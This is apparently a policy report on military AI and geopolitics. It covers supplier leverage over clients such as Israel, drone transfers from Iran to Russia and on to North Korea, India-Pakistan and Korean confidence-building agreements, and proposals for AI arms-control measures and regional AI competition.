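A supplier keeps some control over weapons it has sold because it can refuse to upgrade them, but the buyer still has the weapons. In the 1990s, Israel sold China Harpy drones, which attack radars without further orders once launched. When China sent some back for an upgrade in 2004, the United States objected and cut back its joint weapons projects with Israel. Israel dropped the upgrade, but China still had its drones.

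### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli intelligence branch Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that sources in the unit said it had used the data to research and identify bombing targets. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

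*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites the crackdown as proof that companies as well as governments can hold a "kill switch". Microsoft acted while Washington was still backing Israel's war in Gaza, so a patron state's support may not guarantee that its companies will keep supplying the client.

Unit 8200 had about seven weeks between the Guardian story and Microsoft's cut-off. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries The Guardian's account, reports that as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls apparently left a Dutch data centre within days and that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli army nor Amazon responded to the claim. The speed is plausible, since a connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry that much data in about a week.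 Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed everything up and lost no operational capability.

A court filing from October 2026 casts some doubt on that. American prosecutors have charged a Gazan, Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, with taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, and their evidence includes six phone recordings from Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a Shin Bet representative said Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because of Microsoft's block. The FBI has copies of the six, so the block did not erase their contents. A targeting officer can work from copies, but a court may want the originals. Perhaps the backup was incomplete, or covered only what the army expected to need.

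Microsoft withdrew very little from Israel's defence ministry. It still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. In June, אדלסון (2026) reported in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* that the company had promised stricter checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide.

Google and Amazon may have less freedom to follow its example. In 2021 they won a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to move Israeli government and military data to their clouds. Leaked finance ministry documents cited in an investigation republished by The Wire show that the contract prohibits both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. Breaking this clause would bring legal action and heavy penalties. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft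 to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such conditions. Google replied that its position on the terms governing Nimbus had not changed, and Amazon would not discuss a customer.

So Israel foresaw the problem four years before Microsoft acted and wrote a clause to avoid it. The clause binds only the companies, so the American government could presumably still order them to stop serving Israel, and it has promised Israel little that would prevent this. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) announces joint work on AI, including autonomous systems, but creates no legal obligations and commits no money.

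Cutting off an embedded system can also hurt the side that does it. RUSI describes the American defence department's separation from Anthropic as a slow process of disentangling staff, assets and knowledge. Work that depended on an account can take months to rebuild, even though closing the account takes only a day.

### Drones and experience for North Korea

A supplier that shares a weapon's design can lose control of it, as Iran has with Russia. From about early 2022, Iran gave Russia attack drones and the technology to make them, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026). A factory in Tatarstan now mass-produces the Geran-2, Russia's version of Iran's Shahed-136, and Russia can make hundreds a day. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russian engineers changing the drone's navigation, communications and engines in cycles of weeks. Iran could not stop this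 production if it wanted to, and Russia may by now know more about the weapon than Iran does.

Russia seems to be passing some of that knowledge to North Korea. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said Moscow had agreed to help North Korea make Shahed-type drones at home, which he described as mainly "technology transfer" (Kyiv Independent). North Koreans may also be learning in Tatarstan. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) mention reports of up to 12,000 North Korean workers and engineers at the factory there, which also depends on Chinese components and machine tools.

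Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* (2025) attributes the number of North Korean workers to Ukrainian intelligence, which gave it as Russia's plan for the end of 2025. It is unclear how many came or what work they do there. The type of work affects how much they learn, since attaching wings teaches much less than adjusting the guidance system.

Russia has also supplied North Korea with finished equipment. An 11-country report summarised by KVIA lists air defence equipment, electronic warfare systems, and data on how the country's ballistic missiles performed, which helped improve their guidance. South Korea and the United States, two of the 11, have reasons to stress the threat, but Russia fired those missiles at Ukraine and so would have had the data.

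Combat experience may be the most lasting transfer from Russia to North Korea. In April 2026, North Korea opened a memorial with the names of more than 2,200 soldiers killed fighting for Russia. ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, thinks the North Korean army is using what the survivors learned about small drones, jamming and dispersed command in its training and purchases.

Very little of this has been shown to be AI. Kim Jong Un's calls for AI in drones, including one reported in 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* (2025), show only that he wants it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says North Korea is working with Russia on military AI but gives no details. Researchers at the American think tank CSIS judged in 2026 that North Korea's large drones copy American airframes without carrying comparable equipment.

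Russia could do a good deal for North Korea's military AI without sending any software, by sharing footage from the war in Ukraine for training models. According to Chatham House, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister has said that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Russia presumably has a large collection of its own, and some of it would fit on a few hard drives. North Korean programmers could use it to train a model to recognise trucks and tanks from above. Nobody has shown that Russia has handed over such footage.

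*Strategic Opportunism* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, argues that an end to the war in Ukraine could weaken the partnership between Russia and North Korea or end it in its present form. Russia would then have less to offer or withhold, while North Korea would keep what it had learned.

### Chinese and Russian help for Iran

Russia did much less for Iran. It provided nothing meaningful during the June 2025 war, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), and Iran then looked more to China, including for BeiDou, the Chinese counterpart to GPS. An advisory commission to the US Congress reported in March 2026 that Iran may be using BeiDou to guide missiles and drones, but that public evidence "does not yet allow for a definitive assessment" (quoted in The Watch, an American military magazine).

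Even if Iran uses BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, that is little evidence of China's intentions, because anyone with a receiver can use BeiDou's open signal. China could refuse Iran the encrypted military signal, but it could hardly switch off the open signal for Iran without affecting neighbouring countries.

Supplying satellite images is more of a choice. Iran secretly obtained access to a Chinese reconnaissance satellite, TEE-01B, in late 2024, according to a Financial Times report cited in Al Majalla's *How China's Earth Eye helped Iran target US bases*. It used the satellite to track sites in four Arab countries. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, argues that Iranian strikes that first looked lucky probably relied on such foreign data. In May 2026, the United States sanctioned several China-based companies for supplying images that helped Iran.

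The Chinese company MizarVision uses AI to analyze satellite images from commercial suppliers, some of them Western. It has no satellites of its own (EurAsian Times, 2026). Before the war, it was posting annotated images of American aircraft, ships and bases on social media, and Iran later attacked some of the places shown. Iran could have followed the posts like anyone else, so it is not obvious that China "supplied" anything, although Beijing could probably make the company stop posting them.

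The evidence against Russia is weaker. American intelligence agencies saw signs that Moscow gave Iran satellite intelligence on US ships and bases, according to a New York Times report cited by The Watch. bne IntelliNews' *Iran turns to China's BeiDou satellites* found no confirmation that Russia was providing real-time targeting help. Russia has only a handful of dedicated reconnaissance satellites, so Asia Times expects any Russian help to be selective and Chinese commercial images to cover a wider area. By July Iranian missiles were hitting more accurately, and The New Arab's *Are Russia and China helping Iran's military campaign?* (2026) reviewed claims that foreign help explained the improvement. But Iran had also had five months of practice, against defenders who were using up their interceptors.

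China usually responds to such accusations, mostly about Ukraine, by saying that it sells no lethal weapons to either side and strictly controls goods with military uses. Pictures of an air base are not lethal weapons, so the denial could be true even if the help was real.

Components are the hardest to trace. Ukraine shot down an upgraded Shahed that had an Iranian design and an Nvidia processor and was launched by Russia, a combination no government had decided to supply.

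### India buys without an alliance

The United States has no duty to defend India but sells it a growing amount of military technology. In February 2025 Trump and Modi announced an Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance. They also welcomed a partnership between the American arms company Anduril and India's Mahindra Group. The two companies' plans include AI-enabled defences against drones. India has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI and chip supply chains. *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists India as a member alongside Israel and South Korea.

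India remembers past cut-offs. According to a widely repeated Indian account, the United States refused it GPS data during the 1999 Kargil conflict, which helped persuade it to build its own navigation system. India also has many other suppliers. When the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods in August 2025 over purchases of Russian oil, India kept buying the oil for months. A threat to withhold drone parts would probably have had even less effect.

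### Does supply restrain a client or embolden it?

Some argue that a patron has leverage because a client that depends on it has to listen. Miller and Kurtzer, two former American diplomats, argued in *There's Never Been a President Like Trump on Israel* (January 2026) that Trump's unmatched leverage left Netanyahu little room for manoeuvre.

The opposing argument is that dependable help makes a client bolder. If the patron will replace lost weapons and shoot down incoming missiles, fighting does the client less harm. The patron's reputation also suffers if the client loses, so the client has little reason to believe a threat to stop supplying it.

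Both arguments held within about a day in June 2026. Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

1. On Sunday 7 June Israel struck a Hezbollah target in Beirut, having told the American regional command but not the White House. Iran fired missiles at Israel in reply.
2. Trump asked Netanyahu not to retaliate. Netanyahu did not take this as "a firm 'Don't'", an Israeli source said, and Israel bombed a petrochemical plant and targets in Tehran.
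3. Iran fired again. American forces took no part in the Israeli strikes but helped to intercept the missiles.
4. On Monday Israel prepared its largest attack on Iran since April. Trump warned Netanyahu that he would be "on your own very soon", and Netanyahu cancelled it on condition that Iran stopped too.

Netanyahu could defy a mild request on Sunday and still count on American interceptors. On Monday Trump explicitly threatened to withhold them, and Israel could not have replaced them before the next Iranian salvo. The threat restrained Israel only against Iran. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that Israel would keep fighting Hezbollah in southern Lebanon. Trump had tried to forbid attacks in Lebanon before. Axios' *Trump shocked Netanyahu with post declaring Lebanon strikes "prohibited"* (2026) describes an April social media post that stunned Israeli officials, but Israel bombed Beirut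 seven weeks later.

None of this depended on AI. Threatening to cut off Israel's cloud services probably would not have got Trump the same result by Monday evening, because Israel had already planned the strikes and keeps some of its computing at home. Losing targeting software would do more harm in a campaign of several weeks, when an army has to keep finding new targets.

Using leverage also has drawbacks. Analysts quoted by Jewish Insider thought that holding Israel back made American threats less credible and encouraged Iran. Later events only partly support this view. Iran agreed to the June memorandum within ten days, but the truce soon collapsed. There was a drawback in Israeli domestic politics as well. More than two-thirds of Israelis thought Trump's policies were damaging their country, according to Chatham House's *Netanyahu is caught between Trump and a hard place* (2026), and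 Netanyahu hoped to win votes by standing up to him.

China's influence over Iran also came mainly from oil purchases rather than AI. China used its position as Iran's main oil customer to urge it back to negotiations, according to Unipath, a magazine published by the American command that fought the war. China could influence Pakistan in a similar way, because Pakistan's networked air force needs Chinese parts and updates. Russia is badly placed to restrain North Korea, because it has needed North Korean troops and workers, and much of what it gave in return cannot be taken back.

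This evidence suggests that supply restrains a client when the patron can stop it quickly, the client has no ready substitute, and the patron is visibly willing to let the client suffer. Otherwise, supply is more likely to embolden the client. A patron can cut off cloud AI faster than almost any weapon, but the client can replace it by moving its data and software to a competitor. Berger expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers if cut-offs become common. Each cut-off gives other customers a reason to demand a Nimbus clause or run open-weight models on their own machines.

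### Export rules and the promise of human control

The understanding on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting does not cover sales, so the United States and China could each fully comply with it while selling drones that choose their own targets.

American and Chinese export rules govern who may buy and for what broad purpose, but they leave the degree of human control to the buyer. American law limits buyers of weapons to purposes such as self-defence and forbids them to pass the weapons on without permission. The Commerce Department separately licenses chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses. The Biden administration's chip rule, since abandoned, would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. China has required licences for many drones and drone parts since 2023, and it bars exporters from knowingly selling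 other civilian drones for military use.

The more relevant limits on Russia come from the United Nations. Russia voted for the resolutions that ban arms trade with North Korea, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025), the group of 11 countries behind the report on Russian transfers, calls the two countries' military cooperation unlawful. UN restrictions on arms for Iran returned in September 2025, but Russia and China reject them as invalid. A rule covering only the AI in a weapon would do little where a ban on transferring the weapon has failed.

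The nearest thing to an export rule on human control is in Microsoft's terms of service, which require customers, including Israel's defence ministry, to keep human oversight of the AI they use. But Microsoft does not look at its customers' data, and its president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself. A government that wrote human control into its arms sales would also have trouble checking compliance, because it would have to learn how long a foreign officer looked at each target before approving it.

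## Agreements between rivals and whether they can cover AI

Rivals would find it even harder than a supplier does to check how an army uses AI. Still, India and Pakistan have kept one promise to each other since 1991, through several crises, partly because it needs so little checking. Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. These are limited steps, such as hotlines or advance notice of tests, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. India and China also have them, the two Koreas used to, and Israel and Iran have none.

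Most ideas for extending these measures to AI concern military systems already in service. A pledge not to attack data centres would also affect frontier AI.

### India and Pakistan: small promises, mostly kept

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistani officials feared that India would do the same to their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 31 December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites or help anyone else to. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* lists the protected sites as reactors, plants that make, enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and stores of radioactive material. Each year the governments exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites, but they do not have to describe what happens there. The agreement provides for no inspections, and each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete.

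Every 1 January, an official in Islamabad hands an Indian diplomat a list of Pakistan's nuclear installations and facilities, and an official in New Delhi hands a Pakistani diplomat India's list (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). It took place less than eight months after the two countries had fought, and after Pakistan had claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India.

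Neither side is known to have hit a listed site in May 2025. The pledge may have had little to do with this, since bombing a reactor could have spread fallout across the border and provoked a nuclear response.

The Indian and Pakistani armies' directors of military operations have had a hotline since 1971 and normally use it every week. In February 2021 they agreed to renew a ceasefire along the Line of Control, and firing there fell sharply. They used the hotline again to end the fighting of May 2025. It works well when both governments want to stop fighting, but it has not prevented either from starting a conflict.

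Under a 2005 agreement, each government must give the other at least three days' notice before it test-fires a ballistic missile. A 2007 agreement also requires each to tell the other at once about an accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread radiation across the border or start a nuclear war.

Neither the 2005 nor the 2007 agreement covered an accident on 9 March 2022, when the Indian air force launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake during maintenance. It flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. The 2005 agreement covers only tests of ballistic missiles, and the 2007 agreement did not apply because the missile carried no nuclear warhead. India could still have used the hotline, but it took two days to explain the launch publicly, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it. Rules for AI could easily have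 the same gap, because armies keep adding AI to weapons that no agreement mentions.

### India and China: rules for a line nobody has drawn

India and China tried to regulate something harder, the daily behaviour of thousands of soldiers. They signed four main agreements:

- In 1993 they promised not to use force along the Line of Actual Control and to keep few troops near it.
- In 1996 they banned shooting and explosions within two kilometres of the line, and agreed to limit heavy weapons and large exercises in the area.
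- In 2005 they agreed that patrols meeting face to face would stop, avoid force and return to base.
- In 2013 they banned following the other side's patrols and arranged more meetings between officers.

None of these agreements settled where the line runs. Under its own terms, the 1996 agreement's full implementation depended on a common understanding of the line. The two governments exchanged maps of the short middle section, but in the early 2000s they gave up on exchanging maps of the rest.

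At Galwan in 2020, soldiers broke most of these rules and killed each other. India's foreign minister said the Indian troops were carrying guns, but the ban on shooting held that night and probably saved lives. Within three months, each army was accusing the other of firing warning shots elsewhere in Ladakh, the first shots on that border in decades.

The ban on shooting may have lasted longest because everyone can hear a shot, which makes a violation obvious. It is harder to establish that a patrol on disputed ground has broken an agreement, because each side's map shows the ground as its own.

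### The Korean agreement of 2018

The two Koreas signed the most ambitious of these agreements on 19 September 2018. They banned artillery drills within five kilometres of the land border, set up zones at sea where neither navy would fire, and closed the airspace near the border to most military flights. Drones had to stay at least 10 kilometres from the border in the west and 15 in the east. Each army took 11 guard posts out of use and sent soldiers across the border to check that the other had done the same.

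The checks went well, but the limits did not last. In December 2022 five North Korean drones flew into the South, and one reached northern Seoul. When the North launched a spy satellite in November 2023, the South suspended the no-fly rules to watch the border more closely. The North renounced the whole agreement a day later and began to rebuild its guard posts. The South suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

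South Korea relies on surveillance aircraft far more than North Korea does, so the no-fly rules restrict it more. An agreement that limited AI-assisted surveillance would have the same weakness of restricting one side more than the other.

Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president since June 2025, promised in his first summer to restore the agreement step by step. A year later he left that promise out of his main speech on North Korea and proposed a formal end to the Korean War instead, according to 이데일리's *李대통령 경축사, 919 군사합의 복원 빠지고…"전쟁 끝내자" 제안* (2026). In September he admitted that dialogue with the North had stopped, according to IANS's *South Korean President Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime* (2026). Three days after that speech, an explosion in the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean service members. Seoul blamed North Korean mines, and the US-led United Nations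 Command called the incident a violation of the 1953 armistice, according to Yi's *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (2026). Lee still promised practical steps to reduce tension.

Some communication survives. In October 2024 the North Korean army telephoned American forces to say that it was about to fortify the border and wanted to avoid an accidental clash.

Israel and Iran have no hotline, no agreement to notify each other of missile tests and no diplomatic relations. They pass messages through other governments. A pledge like the one India and Pakistan signed in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, would forbid strikes that Israel has carried out in two wars since June 2025. Israel considers stopping an Iranian bomb a matter of survival.

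### Why some promises lasted

The nuclear-site pledge and the missile notices cover a few things that a government can count. A diplomat can check compliance by reading a list or seeing whether a warning came before a test. Neither agreement limits forces, so India can comply with both without becoming weaker against China.

India's record at the United Nations fits this explanation. In 2025 a UN committee adopted a Pakistani text on regional confidence-building measures by consensus, according to Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions*. India therefore let it pass. But India regularly opposes Pakistan's resolution on regional limits to conventional arms. In November 2026 only India and Israel voted against it, with 180 states in favour (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). In 2024 India's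 diplomats had called a regional balance of military capabilities "both unrealistic and unacceptable" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*, 2024).

These promises may instead have lasted because they required so little. The Indus Waters Treaty survived three wars, but India suspended it in 2025 because losing the water would hurt Pakistan. By contrast, neither country would gain much by withholding a list of reactors. An AI agreement designed to last might therefore change very little.

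### What the six states have supported so far

In December 2025, the General Assembly voted on three non-binding resolutions about military AI. The third concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Two months later, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons | 2026 summit text |
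|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Abstained | For | For | Not endorsed |
| Pakistan | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent | Endorsed |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| Iran | Not against | Abstained | Abstained | Not endorsed |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| South Korea | Not against | For or absent | For or absent | Endorsed |

Most of the vote records come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* adds that India, Pakistan and China abstained in the vote on nuclear command.

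According to Khan, Pakistan calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while India prefers flexible norms under existing law. Each country's position suits its interests, since India has the larger military AI programme and would give up more under a ban.

But India has softened its position. It voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024)) and abstained a year later (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024)). In 2025 it voted in favour, and its diplomats thanked the sponsors for trying "to accommodate our concerns" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025)). India also supported the general resolution on military AI, but denied that human rights law creates obligations in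 armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanations of Vote (Post Voting) Other Disarmament Measures* (2025)).

Israel, by contrast, abstained in the 2023 and 2024 votes on autonomous weapons and voted against in 2025. The United States also voted against in 2025, after not doing so in the previous two years. North Korea switched from abstaining to voting against in 2024, joining Russia. Iran abstained in all three years.

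Countries negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva, under a convention on especially harmful conventional weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they agreed to develop rules within two years. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Iran and North Korea do not belong to the convention, so even binding rules would not apply to them.

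The military AI summits have lost support. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit initially signed its declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), but more than 60 countries had endorsed the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to RSIS (2026). The signatories of the A Coruña declaration affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and promise to share information about their national oversight where security allows. Pakistan has signed but India has not, so Pakistan has not made these promises to India.

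### A declaration on nuclear launch

The easiest of Khan's proposals is for India and Pakistan to declare publicly that humans will control any nuclear launch and that neither will delegate that control to an autonomous system. India's representative already told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, according to News On AIR (2026). Pakistan could make a matching statement without changing its forces, and the two could then exchange letters.

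Neither country could detect a breach by the other. India, for example, would not let Pakistan inspect its launch software. An officer who fired because of a computer's false warning would also not be breaking the promise. The declaration would mostly help by giving officials in both countries a reason to refuse a more automated system later.

The wording of any agreement would matter a great deal. The UN resolution of December 2025 demanded human control over whole command, control and communications systems, including early warning. RSIS notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained, including several that already promise human control over launch. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds that the resolution and India's statement share the same basic conviction, yet India abstained. India and Pakistan would probably both accept a sentence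 limited to the decision to launch.

A declaration would be harder to get elsewhere. North Korea voted against the UN text, and its 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a declaration about them.

### A drone hotline and a pause before firing

Khan also proposes a dedicated channel for drone incidents. Each army would name officers who could answer at any hour, and the two armies would agree on how to identify a drone and reduce tensions after one crosses the border. They might also announce routine flights near the border. A 1991 agreement already keeps combat aircraft 10 kilometres from the border, but it was not written for swarms of small drones.

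Officials would get regular practice using the hotline, because smugglers often fly drugs and guns across the Punjab border. In a crisis, its usefulness would depend on honest answers, and a government that noticed a refusal to answer might still miss a lie. Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of 7–8 May 2025. It could have given the same denial over the hotline, and India would have doubted it. The hotline would help most when a denial was true, for instance if militants had launched the drone, and when wreckage or radar data could support it.

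India would worry that Pakistan could use the channel to disown attacks by groups that India says Pakistan supports. But India would lose little by listening, and the channel limits no weapons. Of all the proposals, it is the most similar to the agreements that have lasted. The obstacle for the Koreas is simpler, because North Korea does not answer the South's calls.

Khan suggests that each army adopt "pause and verify" rules, under which an automated air-defence system would need a second confirmation of any ambiguous alert before firing at additional targets. Afterwards, the two armies would tell each other which systems had fired and what they had misidentified.

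Whether an air-defence crew can pause before firing depends on how fast the incoming weapon is. In 30 seconds, a propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres, while a BrahMos missile covers about 25. Commanders could accept a 30-second delay for slow drones but would refuse it for fast missiles. They also would not want to publish the length of the pause, since an attacker could plan around it. The rival could see that a crew had fired, but not whether it had paused first.

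Neither India nor Pakistan needs the other's consent to require a second check. India shot down its own helicopter in 2019 and would benefit from the check whatever Pakistan did. It would make more sense for each army to adopt the rule for its own benefit and negotiate only over the explanations that follow a mistake.

CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, asks for something broader: talks on new technologies in command and control, and agreements on responsible military AI. It presents India as the main source of the danger, which Indian officials are unlikely to welcome. As a modest first step, the two countries could exchange documents. CISS mentions that India launched guidelines for evaluating trustworthy military AI in 2024, and Pakistan could offer whatever it uses in return.

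### No hacking near nuclear command

A successful cyberattack on nuclear command could do more damage than a stray drone. If officers thought someone had altered their early-warning data, they might act quickly for fear of losing control. Khan therefore suggests an informal understanding that neither side will carry out cyber operations against nuclear command or connected systems.

It is unclear what the two governments would declare. Hackers could use a list of protected networks to find targets, while a general promise would leave each side unsure which power grids or telephone exchanges were covered. Breaches would also be hard to establish. The victim might not discover an intruder for months, if ever, and might not know who it was. It also could not easily tell whether the intruder had come to read messages or to disable the system.

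Intelligence agencies on both sides would object, because they want to know whether the other side is preparing to launch. South Korea would have another reason to refuse, since its plan to stop the North's missiles before launch could include disrupting the orders to fire them. The understanding might still discourage reckless operations, but neither side could rely on it in a crisis.

### A list of data centres not to be attacked

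The 1988 pledge by India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities looks like a natural model for protecting data centres. The two countries would exchange the data centres' coordinates every January and promise not to attack the listed sites. A missile strike would clearly breach the agreement, but sabotage or a cut power cable might not.

The first difficulty is deciding what to list, because the list also gives the rival a set of targets. Suppose India has 40 large data centres, four of which run military software. Pakistan can find all 40, because they need big cooling plants and power lines and their owners advertise them, but it does not know which four are military. If it destroyed eight of the 40 at random with eight missiles, it would hit 0.8 military sites on average (8 × 4/40).

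| India's list | What Pakistan learns | Missiles needed to be sure of destroying all four military sites |
|---|---|---|
| No list | Nothing | 40 |
| The 36 civilian sites | The other four are military | 4, with no breach of the pledge |
| All 40 sites | Nothing about which are military | 40, each one a breach |

An accurate list of only the civilian sites would therefore expose the military ones by elimination, so the Indian army would oppose it. A list of every site would not reveal which ones are military, but Pakistan would have promised not to attack computers that help India find Pakistani guns. The nuclear lists have the same gap in principle, but warheads are much easier to hide than a building that uses as much power as a town.

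A list would also go out of date quickly because military software, unlike a reactor, is easy to move. A cloud company can move it into a protected building overnight, and Pakistan would have no way to notice. The attacker also has less reason for restraint than with a reactor, because a burning data centre does not send fallout across the border.

Pakistan would probably refuse to extend the 1988 pledge to data centres. NTI reports that India has repeatedly proposed extending it to civilian and economic targets and that Pakistan has always rejected this. India has far more such targets, so Pakistan would be giving up a threat and getting little protection in return. North Korea would be in the same position with South Korea, and Iran has already used attacks on data centres to put pressure on richer opponents.

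The pledge would also work against MAIM, which needs data centres to be vulnerable. If the United States and China made it, it would protect the frontier projects that each wants to be able to stop in the other country. India and Pakistan have no such projects at present, so this objection is mostly theoretical for them.

A very short list might be more realistic. Each country could name three sites that hold hospital records or process payments and do no military work. Equal numbers would make the exchange look fairer to Pakistan. India would reveal little about its four military sites, since they would still be hidden among 37 unlisted ones.

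## Do regional rivals race for frontier AI or for imported and open models?

Neither India nor Pakistan has a frontier AI project for the other to sabotage, and most regional rivals are in the same position. They download open-weight models, rent American services, buy weapons with built-in software, or build national models that fall short of the frontier. South Korea is aiming higher, but it wants to match China's best models rather than anything in North Korea. The competition discussed here is over general-purpose models, not the military AI that armies already use. No regional state is known to be pursuing superintelligence.

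### A test for a race

Two states are racing for frontier AI if both want the same capability and at least one changes its effort because of what the other is doing. Growth in both programmes isn't enough to show a race, because both states may be responding to the same outside events. In AI, those events have mostly been the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1, which encouraged national programmes in countries that have no quarrel with each other.

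Good evidence of a race would be a budget that jumped after a rival released a model, or a project designed to match that model. Officials' statements are weaker evidence, because a ministry that wants money has a reason to exaggerate the threat from a rival, and a government that fears a rival may not want to admit it.

A test that requires rivals to seek the same capability leaves out some real arms races. If Pakistan uses decoys to counter Indian targeting software, it is responding to India, but a limit on training large models would not affect the decoys. The United States and China pass the test, since Chinese laboratories measure themselves against American ones and Washington restricts chip sales partly to slow the Chinese laboratories down.

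| Dyad | Own frontier attempt | Adapted open models | Imported services | Main stated motive | Race for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | India: a trillion-parameter model due by early 2027. Pakistan: none known | India: Chinese models on Indian servers. Pakistan: little public evidence | India: American chatbots. Pakistan: Chinese networked weapons | India: less dependence on foreign suppliers. Pakistan: offsetting India's military lead | No |
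| India–China | China: several laboratories near the frontier. India: as above | India: Chinese models. China: mostly its own | India: American chatbots. China: chips rented abroad | India: as above. China: not falling behind the United States | Weakly, on India's side only |
| Israel–Iran | Neither state has one | Israel: has a domestic open-weight developer. Iran: a national platform built on open-source software | Israel: American clouds. Iran: American chatbots, through accounts that break the rules | Israel: none tied to Iran. Iran: self-reliance and regional leadership | No |
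| North Korea–South Korea | South: a project due to start in March 2027. North: none known | South: its contest favours models trained from scratch. North: unknown | South: American chips. North: American chatbots under false names | South: industry and cyber defence. North: better drones | No |

India's reaction to DeepSeek-R1 is the only arguable case of regional rivals racing each other in AI, because R1's release spurred India's plans for a national model. But India would probably have done much the same if a French company had built R1, and China has shown no sign of reacting to India's models.

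South Korea's frontier project is also a response to foreign models, chiefly Claude Mythos. This makes South Korea a distant competitor of China and of its protector, the United States.

The table depends on public evidence, which is better for some columns than for others. A frontier project would need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it would be harder to hide than a team adapting a downloaded model, which might need only one room.

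### What training, adapting and running cost

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Training takes less total computation than many outsiders assumed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The largest may have taken more.

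The table below converts such figures into chips and dollars. It assumes that an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek used that price to estimate the cost of its V3 model, but actual prices vary.

| Route | Example | Chips | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train near the frontier | A run of 10^26 operations | 23,000 H100s for 100 days | About $110 million |
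| Train a strong open model | Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 | 1,300 H100s for 100 days | About $6.5 million |
| Fine-tune an open model | One billion tokens, 32 billion parameters in use at a time | 16 H100s for about 7 hours | A few hundred dollars |
| Run an open model | Weights of about one terabyte | 13 to 16 H100s | About $30 an hour |

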